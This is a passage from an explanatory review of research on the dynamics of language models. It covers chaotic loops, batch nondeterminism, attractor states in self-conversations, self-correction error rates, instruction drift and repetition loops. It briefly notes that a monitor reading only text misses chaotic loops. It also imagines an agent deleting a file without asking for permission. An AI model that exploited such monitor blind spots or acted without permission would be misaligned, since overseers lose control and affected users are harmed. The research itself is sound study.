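The loop moves between the two regimes in ways known from simple equations. In one region, a cycle of 3 steps became a cycle of 6, then 12, then 24, and then chaos. In a wide class of systems, the intervals between successive doublings shrink by a ratio that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692. The last ratio Jones measured was 4.6688. Jones also used the model's derivatives to forecast how long a trajectory lingers where a cycle has just disappeared. One formula was accurate to within one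 repetition in 42 of 48 tests, but it was the main forecast only in the second round, where it met that standard in 18 of 24 tests.

A loop can be chaotic even when its text repeats. In one scan, 65 of 182 chaotic loops repeated the same sequence of most probable tokens for all 2,000 steps while the token probabilities kept changing. A monitor that reads only the text would classify these 65 loops as periodic.

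A single step also doesn't reliably show whether small differences will grow over many steps. In one stable cycle of eight steps, every step could stretch differences in some direction, by factors of 1.2 to 21, yet over the full cycle differences in every direction shrank.

### Proofs of attracting cycles

Jones supplemented measurements with proofs for three cycles in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The proofs use interval arithmetic and cover the real model, with all 24 layers and its full vocabulary. The first shows that a cycle of exactly eight steps exists. A program places a tiny box around each of the eight computed states and proves that exactly one true cycle passes through the boxes. It then encloses the product of the eight Jacobians in intervals and shows that repeated passes around the cycle shrink every small disturbance. The cycle is therefore attracting, meaning nearby states converge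 to it.

The other two proofs show that an attracting two-step cycle and an attracting three-step cycle both exist at the same temperature and steering strength, so the long-run text depends on where the loop starts. For these cycles, the computed bounds guaranteed that small differences had shrunk after four passes, but not after one or two. The check has to allow for temporary growth, as in the two-variable system.

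The proofs succeed on a whole model because they cover very little of its state space. The guaranteed region around the two-step cycle has a radius of 2⁻⁶⁸¹, or about 10⁻²⁰⁵, far below the rounding error of ordinary arithmetic. The true region is probably much larger, but its size is unproved. Chaos in these loops has been measured but not proved. A separate program rechecked the final inequalities, but not the large matrix products behind them, which come from a single run. Jones's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI agents wrote and ran the code under Jones's direction.

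### Rounding errors and batches

A computer's result for a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor usually handles several requests in a batch and may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so one user's answer can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens but not these differences.

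Jones tested how much small differences matter in the soft-token loop. He ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each in 64-bit arithmetic, from the same starting state but with a different batch layout. The two runs came to differ in their most probable tokens in 173 of the chaotic loops and only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the step predicted from their exponents. When the batch layout was kept fixed, the two runs of every loop were identical to the last bit.

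This contrast disappears in bfloat16, the precision that most language models use. Nearly all pairs of runs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

Jones then measured how often changing the batch layout altered the final answers to 256 school mathematics problems. The sampled runs in the table used the same random numbers in both layouts.

| Model | Answers changed with soft tokens | Answers changed with ordinary tokens |
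|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 2.3% (greedy) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% (sampled) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% (sampled) |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% (sampled) |

Soft tokens are not the main cause of the gap in the first row. When the Soft Thinking program fed back only the most probable token, 17.6 per cent of answers still changed. The program solved at most 30 per cent of the problems, compared with 89 per cent for ordinary greedy decoding, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses.

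For the three reasoning models, nearly all the changes occurred on problems where at least one run reached its length limit. When both runs finished, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with soft tokens and none of 477 with ordinary ones. In a later test of the first DeepSeek model with a longer limit, 17.2 per cent of the sampled answers still changed.

Developers can prevent differences of this kind with programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Jones cites 2025 work on this method by He and Thinking Machines Lab. The method makes a run repeatable on the same machine, but differences between two types of processor can still grow.

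Unlike the soft-token loop, ordinary generation has a growing context and feeds back one definite token, usually picked at random. At temperatures near zero, the soft-token loop approaches greedy decoding by a model that can read only the fixed prompt and its last token. Jones therefore does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in the same sense.

### Committees of models

In some systems, several model-based agents discuss a question in a shared transcript before they vote or make a recommendation. A changed token can then reach every agent that reads the transcript. It might only alter the wording, or it might change a premise behind another agent's vote. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) studies this process in a committee of five agents that discuss a three-option policy question for 20 rounds. Its conclusions are limited to that setting and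 do not imply that every such change alters the final decision, or that committees are more sensitive than single agents.

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) claims more broadly that experimenters can induce instability in committees of language models and partly control it. Deterministic execution does not remove this instability. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still give a very different output when a stray space is added to the input, so repeatability is not evidence of stability. The paper does not claim that all committees are unstable or that their behaviour is mathematically chaotic.

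How far a disturbance spreads also depends on how the committee decides. Under majority voting, one agent changing its vote can reverse a three-to-two decision but not a four-to-one decision.

Jones studied a much simpler exchange, between two copies of the soft-token loop. At each step, each copy's next input contains a share c of the other copy's soft token. For c below one half, this mixing multiplies the difference between the copies by 1 − 2c, while the loop itself multiplies it by e^λ on average. The copies should therefore be able to stay together if c exceeds

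½ · (1 − e^(−λ))

For a loop with λ = 0.437, the threshold is 0.177. The measured growth rates were within 0.051 per step of the theoretical values, but whether a pair locked together also depended on its starting point and on how long Jones observed it. No such simple rule applies to agents that exchange ordinary messages, because their contexts grow and a message is not an average of two vectors.

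### Does a positive exponent mean unsafe behaviour?

Li and colleagues suggest that hallucinations, false statements that sound plausible, may result from chaotic growth of small errors. Their main behavioural evidence is that accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 per cent when they set the smallest 5 per cent of the values in every layer to zero. But this damages the model at every layer, so it does not test sensitivity to a small change in the starting state or measure whether errors grow from one sentence to the next.

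Jones found no link between chaos and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts produced a chaotic soft-token loop, but the gap vanished once Jones accounted for problem difficulty. Slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts, and accuracy on these prompts was about the same in both states. Jones tested no safety property and writes that dynamical instability is "neither misalignment nor evidence of it".

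Part of the reason is that the exponent measures distance between states, while safety depends on what the text says and what an agent does. Suppose two runs calculate 17 × 24. One adds 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and the other subtracts 17 from 17 × 25. Their texts and internal states soon differ, but both get 408.

A negative exponent is not a reliable sign of safety either. A medical chatbot that recommends the same dangerous dose however the user words the question is insensitive to small changes but still unsafe. In the Soft Thinking test, about 21 per cent of the answers changed between runs, but only 6.2 per cent of the problems went from right to wrong or the reverse. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

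Sensitivity matters for safety when a small difference can change an acceptable action into a harmful one. An agent might ask for permission before deleting a file in one run and delete it without asking in another, because two tokens had almost equal scores. The exponent gives testers reason to treat one harmless run as weak evidence about the next, but they can't identify such cases from it. They would have to repeat the task with small changes in wording and batch layout, and count how often the action itself changes.

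## Where does a model settle when it reads its own output?

A Lyapunov exponent compares two runs that start almost alike, but a researcher can also follow a single run to see where it goes. In the simplest case, each output replaces the previous one as input, as when a program repeatedly asks a model to rewrite its last sentence. Because the context doesn't grow, this loop can have an equilibrium, a sentence that the model returns unchanged. The loop might instead cycle among a few sentences or keep producing new ones.

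### How trajectory analysis works

Tacheny's method turns such a run into a few series of numbers. A program runs the loop for a fixed number of steps, saves every output and computes an embedding for each. It then gives each output two similarity scores, where 1 means identical and near 0 means unrelated. The local score compares the output with the one before it, and the global score compares it with the starting text. If the outputs drift slowly but always in the same direction, the local scores stay high while the global scores fall.

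Next, the program looks for clusters, which are stretches of the run whose outputs stay close in meaning. It averages the embeddings in a stretch to find the centre, then calculates the dispersion as 1 minus the similarity between the centre and the output furthest from it. A stretch counts as a cluster if each output has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and the dispersion stays below a set limit. A cluster can include up to two violations in a row.

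Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it settles in one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among several clusters it has visited before, and exploratory if no stable cluster forms.

### Fifty rewrites and fifty negations

Tacheny tested two loops with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.8. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 steps. One prompt told the model to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. The other told it to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

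| Measure | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous output | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters with a dispersion limit of 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Clusters with a limit of 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters with a limit of 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Tacheny classifies the rewriting loop as contractive and the negation loop as exploratory. Because both loops used the same model, he concludes that the prompt determines the regime. He observed no oscillatory loop. The results come from one model and one starting sentence, with one published run per prompt.

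In the rewriting loop, the sentence drifted from its original meaning and then stayed close to its new meaning, but the model was still changing the wording at step 50. By then the sentence had grown from 11 words to 27. The last version has music fostering connections "across cultures and time zones" instead of generations.

Tacheny also reports that dispersion fell as the run went on. With a limit of 0.2, it did fall, from 0.18 in the first cluster to 0.15 in the second. With a limit of 0.1, however, the last two clusters were more dispersed than the first three.

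The published text of the negation loop suggests a different classification. From step 20 to step 50, the sentences alternate between presenting reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic (even steps) and as fixed, objective or ordered (odd steps). At step 35 reality is "an objective, unchanging truth", and at step 36 it is "merely a subjective interpretation". Tacheny himself mentions a continuous oscillation between opposing philosophical positions, but his cluster rule cannot detect strict alternation because it requires each output to resemble the one before. The low global scores show only that the run had moved away from the subject of music, not that it kept moving to new ones.

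### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

To detect when a model is alternating between two outputs, a program has to compare each output with the one two steps earlier. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, reports this comparison for repeated paraphrasing. Eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, and four models did the same with 400 Chinese sentences.

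Wang and colleagues measured changes in wording rather than meaning. They used a scaled edit distance, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and is 0 when the texts are identical. The score for a two-step cycle is 1 minus the average distance between each text and the text two rounds earlier. On English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

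A model that returned the same text every time would also score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove a cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared every round with every other round. In both languages, the even-numbered outputs resembled each other and so did the odd-numbered ones, with larger differences between the two groups. In one example, the wording about the filibuster is "serves as a safeguard to prevent" in round 7, "acts as a protection to stop" in round 8, and the first phrase again in round 9.

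The task helps explain the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the loop cannot stay on one sentence, but it can return to the previous sentence, which is a valid paraphrase of the current one. Wang and colleagues found that the models became more certain of their outputs over successive rounds. The previous text also became easier to predict from the next one, for reasons they leave open. When they told the model to avoid the wording of the last two texts instead of only the last one, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

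GPT-4o-mini gave similar results on other tasks, including polishing a text (0.86), simplifying it (0.83), and translating it back and forth between English and Chinese (0.87). The translation task alternates between two instructions, so a two-step pattern is partly built in, but the high score shows that the text in each language also returned to nearly the same wording.

Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle. It persisted when they picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated among four models. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made successive texts differ more but did not end it, and higher temperatures produced nonsense. The table shows interventions that weakened the cycle to different degrees. In the last three rows, the program edited 5 per cent of the text after every round.

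| Intervention | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands varied vocabulary and sentence structure | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

These edits come close to a proper test of an attractor, which should draw a system back after a disturbance. The loop largely recovered from changes to single words but not from changes to word order. Choosing the least likely of several candidate paraphrases also weakened the cycle, but preserved the meaning somewhat less well. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a candidate at random.

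These cycles are compatible with the contraction that Tacheny found under rewriting, because a loop can contract in meaning while its wording cycles. The two sentences of a paraphrase cycle mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings fall into one cluster. Tacheny's own run contains such a cycle, with the sentences from step 3 to step 12 alternating between a power to bridge cultural divides and an ability to transcend cultural boundaries.

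Geng, Mohamed and colleagues found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that repeated rephrasing and round-trip translation either reached a small set of recurring sentences or kept producing new ones for as long as the run lasted. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), chains of translations increasingly distorted the information. The distortion depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and suitable prompts reduced it.

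### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Two copies of one model can also talk to each other. The context grows with each message, so any claim that such a conversation settles can apply only to the recent messages.

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic's researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says that it emerged without intentional training.

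The card gives word counts for 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5 per cent, about 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions, so it could get there from quite different starting points. When the copies in the open conversations could end the exchange, they thanked each other and stopped after about seven turns, typically without entering the spiritual phase. The full pattern therefore depended partly on a program that kept the conversation going.

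*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the model has a bias towards such themes that is too weak to notice in a single answer but grows as the model builds on its own output. If each message were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, effusiveness would increase about 17-fold over 30 messages. The growth would have to stop somewhere, perhaps where the vocabulary has shrunk to a few words and symbols. The counts would fit this explanation but do not test it.

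### Do later models end up in the same place?

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* is an outside summary of results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic again ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50 per cent), and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46 per cent). According to *Section 7*, another page of the summary, Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50 per cent), and 55 per cent of its conversations ended in coherent loops of comment on the conversation, not in bliss or strings of emoji.

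The 35 per cent for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier finding that every conversation contained the word "consciousness", because the topic count records only each conversation's main subject, and a conversation can use the word without being mainly about consciousness.

The pattern also occurs outside Anthropic's models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five self-conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as the judge, sorted the messages into six phases, with the last two counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

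The six phases form a scale that leads towards bliss, so a model that settles into something else appears to have stopped early. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes one such case, in which two copies of GPT-5.2 spent their conversation refining a "Growth Contract" and asking each other for career details that neither had. Some apparent endpoints may also be accidents of formatting. A reader of the post noted that a strange turn in a Claude Opus 4.5 conversation began with a label that normally marks the user's message, which suggested that the model had confused the two speakers.

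In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for endpoints without deciding in advance what they should contain. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. Ko and Geiping embedded every response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that differences in subject would not hide differences between models. The debates started in a shared region of the embedding space, but each model's final responses ended up in their own region.

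Ko and Geiping support this with a ratio calculated for each model. The numerator is the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model. The denominator is the spread of the model's own endpoints, measured as their average squared distance from their centre. The ratio was above 1 for all eight models listed, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take this as evidence of separation. But the ratio cannot fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of each set. If two models both had endpoints at −1 and 1, the average squared distance between the sets would be 2 and the spread would be 1. The ratio would then be 2, higher than for four of the eight models, even though the endpoints were identical.

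The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected debates ended in similar regions under three different random seeds, and the models still separated when both copies had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against. Computing the embeddings with a different encoder gave similar results. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

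Reaching an attractor does not by itself make a model unsafe. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models dangerous scientific requests after a self-conversation, and the share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve. It rose more after conversations that ended in bliss, but the blissful and other conversations came mostly from different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may have mattered little.

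### What the measurements can miss

An encoder can place a sentence close to its negation. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share a subject and nearly all their words. If a loop alternated between these two sentences and the encoder scored their similarity at 0.9, Tacheny's rule could classify the loop as contractive, with one tight cluster. His negation loop probably escaped this problem because the model also reworded each sentence thoroughly. Reading the outputs or separately checking each pair for contradiction would reveal such an error.

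The result also depends on the thresholds. The same 50 rewritten sentences formed one, two or five clusters, depending on the dispersion limit. Tacheny's claim that only the order of the similarities matters holds if a researcher converts the thresholds along with the scores. But a different encoder can change the order itself, and Tacheny used only one encoder.

The choice of starting texts can matter as much as the encoder. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, an online post, grouped states of the model DeepSeek-V3 and found a "sensual / embodied" cluster, but about a fifth of the conversations fed into the model were close to pornographic. The author doubts that the clusters represent the full range of the model's attractors and suggests using longer and more varied conversations.

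No finite run can show that a loop has settled for good. With a dispersion limit of 0.2, Tacheny's rewriting loop stayed in its first cluster until step 18. A researcher who stopped there would have reported convergence, but by step 21 the loop had moved to a second cluster, and it was still there at step 50. Some of the soft-token loops that Jones studied changed their behaviour only after tens of thousands of steps.

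Under Tacheny's formal definition, a contractive loop must eventually enter one cluster and never leave, but a model that samples randomly and can pick any token will sooner or later leave it. A researcher could instead measure how often the loop leaves a region within a given number of steps, which requires many runs from many starting texts.

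## Can a small fitted model stand in for the language model?

Engineers rarely model every part of a machine. The textbook equation for the e-mail server tracks a single number, the load, and ignores individual messages. Some researchers do the same with language models. They choose one or two measurable quantities, such as accuracy or the severity of the text, and fit a simple equation to how these change from round to round. The equation has a state of fixed size and a clear measure of distance, so they can apply an ordinary stability test to it. But the result carries over to the language model only if the chosen quantities largely determine their own next values and the fitted numbers stay the same.

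### When another round of self-correction helps

Many programs ask a model to check its own answer and revise it, sometimes several times. A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe the process as a Markov chain with two states, correct and incorrect. The error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of correct answers that become wrong in one round, and the error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that become right. If the accuracy before a round is a, the accuracy after it is

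a · (1 − EIR) + (1 − a) · ECR

The round loses a · EIR and gains (1 − a) · ECR, so it helps only if

ECR / EIR > a / (1 − a)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, with an EIR of 0.02 and an ECR of 0.10. One round spoils 18 correct answers and repairs 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.892. The ECR is five times the EIR, but because correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, it would have to be more than nine times the EIR for accuracy to rise. Further rounds lower accuracy towards ECR/(ECR + EIR), or about 0.83. With the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 0.7, accuracy would rise towards 0.83.

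The equilibrium is stable on both sides of the threshold in Liu and Meng's rule, although they call it a stability threshold. Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 − EIR − ECR. This factor is 0.88 in the example and lies strictly between −1 and 1 unless both rates are 0 or both are 1. The rule shows whether accuracy is above or below the equilibrium, and therefore whether the next round will lower or raise accuracy.

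In their experiments, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general reasoning questions, most models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy through self-correction. The exceptions were o3-mini, which gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 0.6, and o4-mini, which stayed level. An EIR of about 0.5 per cent separated these three from the rest. The equation does not imply a fixed boundary, because the tolerable EIR depends on the model's accuracy and ECR. With an accuracy of 0.7 and an ECR of 0.10, a model could have an EIR of up to 4.3 per cent and still improve.

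Liu and Meng also changed one model's EIR directly. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, which cut its EIR from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The same prompt made little difference to models whose EIR was already very low. Changing the EIR of a single model gives stronger evidence than comparing models, which differ in many other ways. The tiny gain suggests that GPT-4o-mini repaired hardly any errors. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent damage, but that real improvement probably requires training.

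Two other papers suggest why strong models benefit so little. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because strong models' errors are harder to fix. A strong model would then have a lower ECR as well as a higher threshold. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested several rules for deciding when to revise. Even under the strictest rule, which required all nine samples to judge the answer incorrect, revision broke more answers than it fixed.

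### Do the two rates stay the same?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same equation to make forecasts in an earlier, peer-reviewed paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. For eight models and eight sets of tasks, they measured the rates in a single round, calculated the accuracy curve from them, and compared it with the accuracy over five actual rounds. They report that the curves agreed closely. When they set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0 to 100 per cent, the model's accuracy always converged to the same level, as the equation implies.

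Part of this success comes from the design of the experiment. In each round the program showed the model only its latest answer, so earlier answers could not influence the next one. In an ordinary conversation, earlier answers stay in the context, so a model that has changed its answer twice may behave differently from one that has kept the same answer throughout.

The rates for a set of questions can also change when the rates for each question stay constant. Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers. In each round, it has a 50 per cent chance of repairing any given one of the first 50, and no chance of repairing the others. In the first round it repairs about 25, an ECR of 25 per cent. Only about 25 of the remaining 75 are repairable, so in the second round it repairs about 12 or 13, and the ECR falls to about 17 per cent. A forecast based on the first round would then be too optimistic,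 although Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) examined how far the rates carry over to new situations. In one step of its experiments on small open models, a model reads another's worked solution before answering. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent.

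Reitich then estimated the rates from two samples of problems and predicted the accuracy on a third. For the second pair of roles, the average error was 0.8 percentage points when the third sample had the same mix of difficulty levels. When he weighted that sample so that only one level counted, the error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to about 3.8 points.

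Extra information in the prompt changed the rates too. Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100. The rates therefore apply to a particular combination of model, prompt, tasks and scoring method, and developers who change any of these have to measure the rates again.

They also need a record of each answer before and after the revision. In a published test that Reitich uses as an example, GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round. The model may have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight correct answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. From the two scores alone, the ECR could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

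### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a whole conversation, measuring drift instead of accuracy. At every turn, it compares a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1. Both read the same conversation, but the reference also receives the user's original goal. The drift D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all tokens, where q is the test model's probability for a token and p is the reference model's. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the test model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37.

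Dongre and colleagues propose that D changes from turn to turn through a systematic tendency, random noise and the effect of any reminders. To estimate the tendency, they fit a straight line to the changes:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t) + noise

A negative b means that D tends to fall after high values, which the paper calls a restoring force. The line crosses zero at −a/b, the estimated equilibrium.

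In one experiment the models rewrote a passage for eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user kept asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In some runs the program repeated the original constraints at turns 3 and 6. The table shows the fitted values, including a comparison of GPT-4.1 with itself. The column 1 + b gives the factor by which each turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

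| Model and condition | b | 1 + b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, no reminders | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, no reminders | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

A negative b does not guarantee a stable equilibrium, although Dongre and colleagues take it as support for one in every case. In the last row, the fitted equilibrium is unstable, because a factor of −1.44 would make a deviation from it change sign and grow by 44 per cent at every turn. The measured divergence did not grow this way, so the estimate of b is probably poor. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, and the reminders altered the process partway through.

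In the first, third and fourth rows, b is close to −1. A series with no restoring force can give the same result. Suppose D is the result of a die roll at each turn. After a 6 the next number is usually lower, and after a 1 it is usually higher. The line fitted to these changes has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at 3.5, although each roll is independent of the last. It also accounts for half of the variance in the changes, close to the 49 per cent reported for GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model without reminders. The data suggest that the divergence did not keep growing over eight turns, but they don't show that anything pulled it back.

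A steady D also does not prove that the conversation kept to the instructions, because the reference model, GPT-4.1, is given the same history as the test model. If the earlier turns have become informal, GPT-4.1 may become informal too, and D stays level while both models move away from the instructions. Dongre and colleagues call GPT-4.1 a strong but imperfect anchor. They also report inconsistent figures for its divergence from itself, ranging from below 0.05 to 1.8.

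With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell for two models in the table and rose for the third. The results were more consistent in a second experiment, where the test models played customers who were shopping or booking flights, and the program restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The average divergence fell by 7.5 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 6.5 per cent for Qwen2-7B and 11.8 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-70B. A separate model rated how well the messages fitted the customer's goal and profile on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. Reminders therefore seem to help, whether or not the equation is right.

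### An equation for escalating severity

Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, proposes an equation for escalation within a model's own reasoning. The state x is the severity of the text, such as its toxicity or bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise pushes x up and down, and its average rate of change is

αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ

The first term represents text building on its own bias, which slows as x approaches 1. The second represents safety training, which Carson assumes has the strongest effect at high severity. The constant γ represents bias that appears spontaneously.

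Carson claims that the equation has a threshold at α = β. If β is larger, severity returns to near zero. If α is larger, severity can keep rising towards 1. A developer who had measured α and β could then tell which of these behaviours to expect from a model.

This threshold does not follow from the equation. Without the constant γ, the rate of change equals x · (α − (α + β)x), which is positive for every severity between zero and α/(α + β) and negative above that. Severity therefore settles at α/(α + β) for all positive values of α and β, and zero is always unstable. This level is 0.25 when α = 1 and β = 3, 0.5 when α and β are equal, and 0.75 when α = 3 and β = 1. It rises smoothly as α increases relative to β, even where α passes β. If the second term were −βx instead of −βx², there would be a threshold at α = β, because small severities would shrink whenever β was larger than α. The prediction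 of a sudden change thus depends on a modelling choice that no measurement supports yet.

Carson's paper contains only theory and simulated curves, with no data from a language model. He writes that measuring the equation's terms would require controlled experiments and a reliable severity scale. He also suggests using the equation for formal verification, with a warning if severity is almost certain to reach a harmful level in finite time. But the noise in his model never vanishes, so severity eventually reaches every level below 1, even in a system that is usually mild. A useful warning would have to depend on how long this takes.

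*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses a similar equation with noise and compares it with published tests of chatbots. In one, 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content. The paper matches its equation to four qualitative features of that test, including harm rates that differ by subject and a rise in severity. Many other equations would produce such features, so the match is weak support for any particular one.

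### How a model escapes from a repetition loop

In Farid's model of repetition loops, the barrier to escape is the gap Δ between the scores of the repeated token and the best alternative, which a program can read directly from the language model. If only these two tokens matter, the probability of leaving the loop at one step is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T)) ≈ e^(−Δ/T)

where T is the temperature. Chemists know this form as the Arrhenius law, which relates the rate of a reaction to an energy barrier and the temperature. With a gap of 5, the probability is about 0.7 per cent at T = 1, so the model leaves after about 150 steps on average. At T = 0.5 the average is about 22,000 steps.

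For text generation, the exponential form follows from the way the program turns scores into probabilities, but the behaviour of the gap has to be measured. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Farid found that the gap widens as the loop repeats and then levels off. If it kept widening by 1 at each step, starting from 5 at T = 1, the total chance of ever leaving the loop would be about 1 per cent. Because it levels off, the chance of leaving at each step stays above some fixed positive value, so the model eventually leaves at any positive temperature.

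A model therefore needs less randomness to escape a loop when the text is longer. The expected number of exits in N steps is roughly N · e^(−Δ/T), which reaches 1 when T = Δ/ln N. For a gap Δ of 5, this temperature T is about 1.09 for 100 steps and 0.54 for 10,000. Farid measured this dependence on ln N and also found that larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop.

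Leaving a loop does not guarantee good text. GPT-2 and Pythia produced coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures between those that gave repetition and those that gave nonsense, and for some prompts there was no such range. Farid also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on school mathematics with a limited number of tokens. Its accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.6, which its developer recommends. At lower temperatures it repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens.

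Farid used the escape law to design three controllers for GPT-2. One raises the temperature when a loop begins, another deletes the text back to the start of the loop, and the third adjusts the temperature continuously by feedback. All three removed exact repetition and found the useful range of temperatures without a search, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the trap lies in the context, while the controllers act on the randomness of sampling. Even the controller that deletes the loop leaves the text that led into it. The escape law correctly describes how a model leaves a loop, but it has no variable for the quality of the text that follows.

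### What a reduced state leaves out

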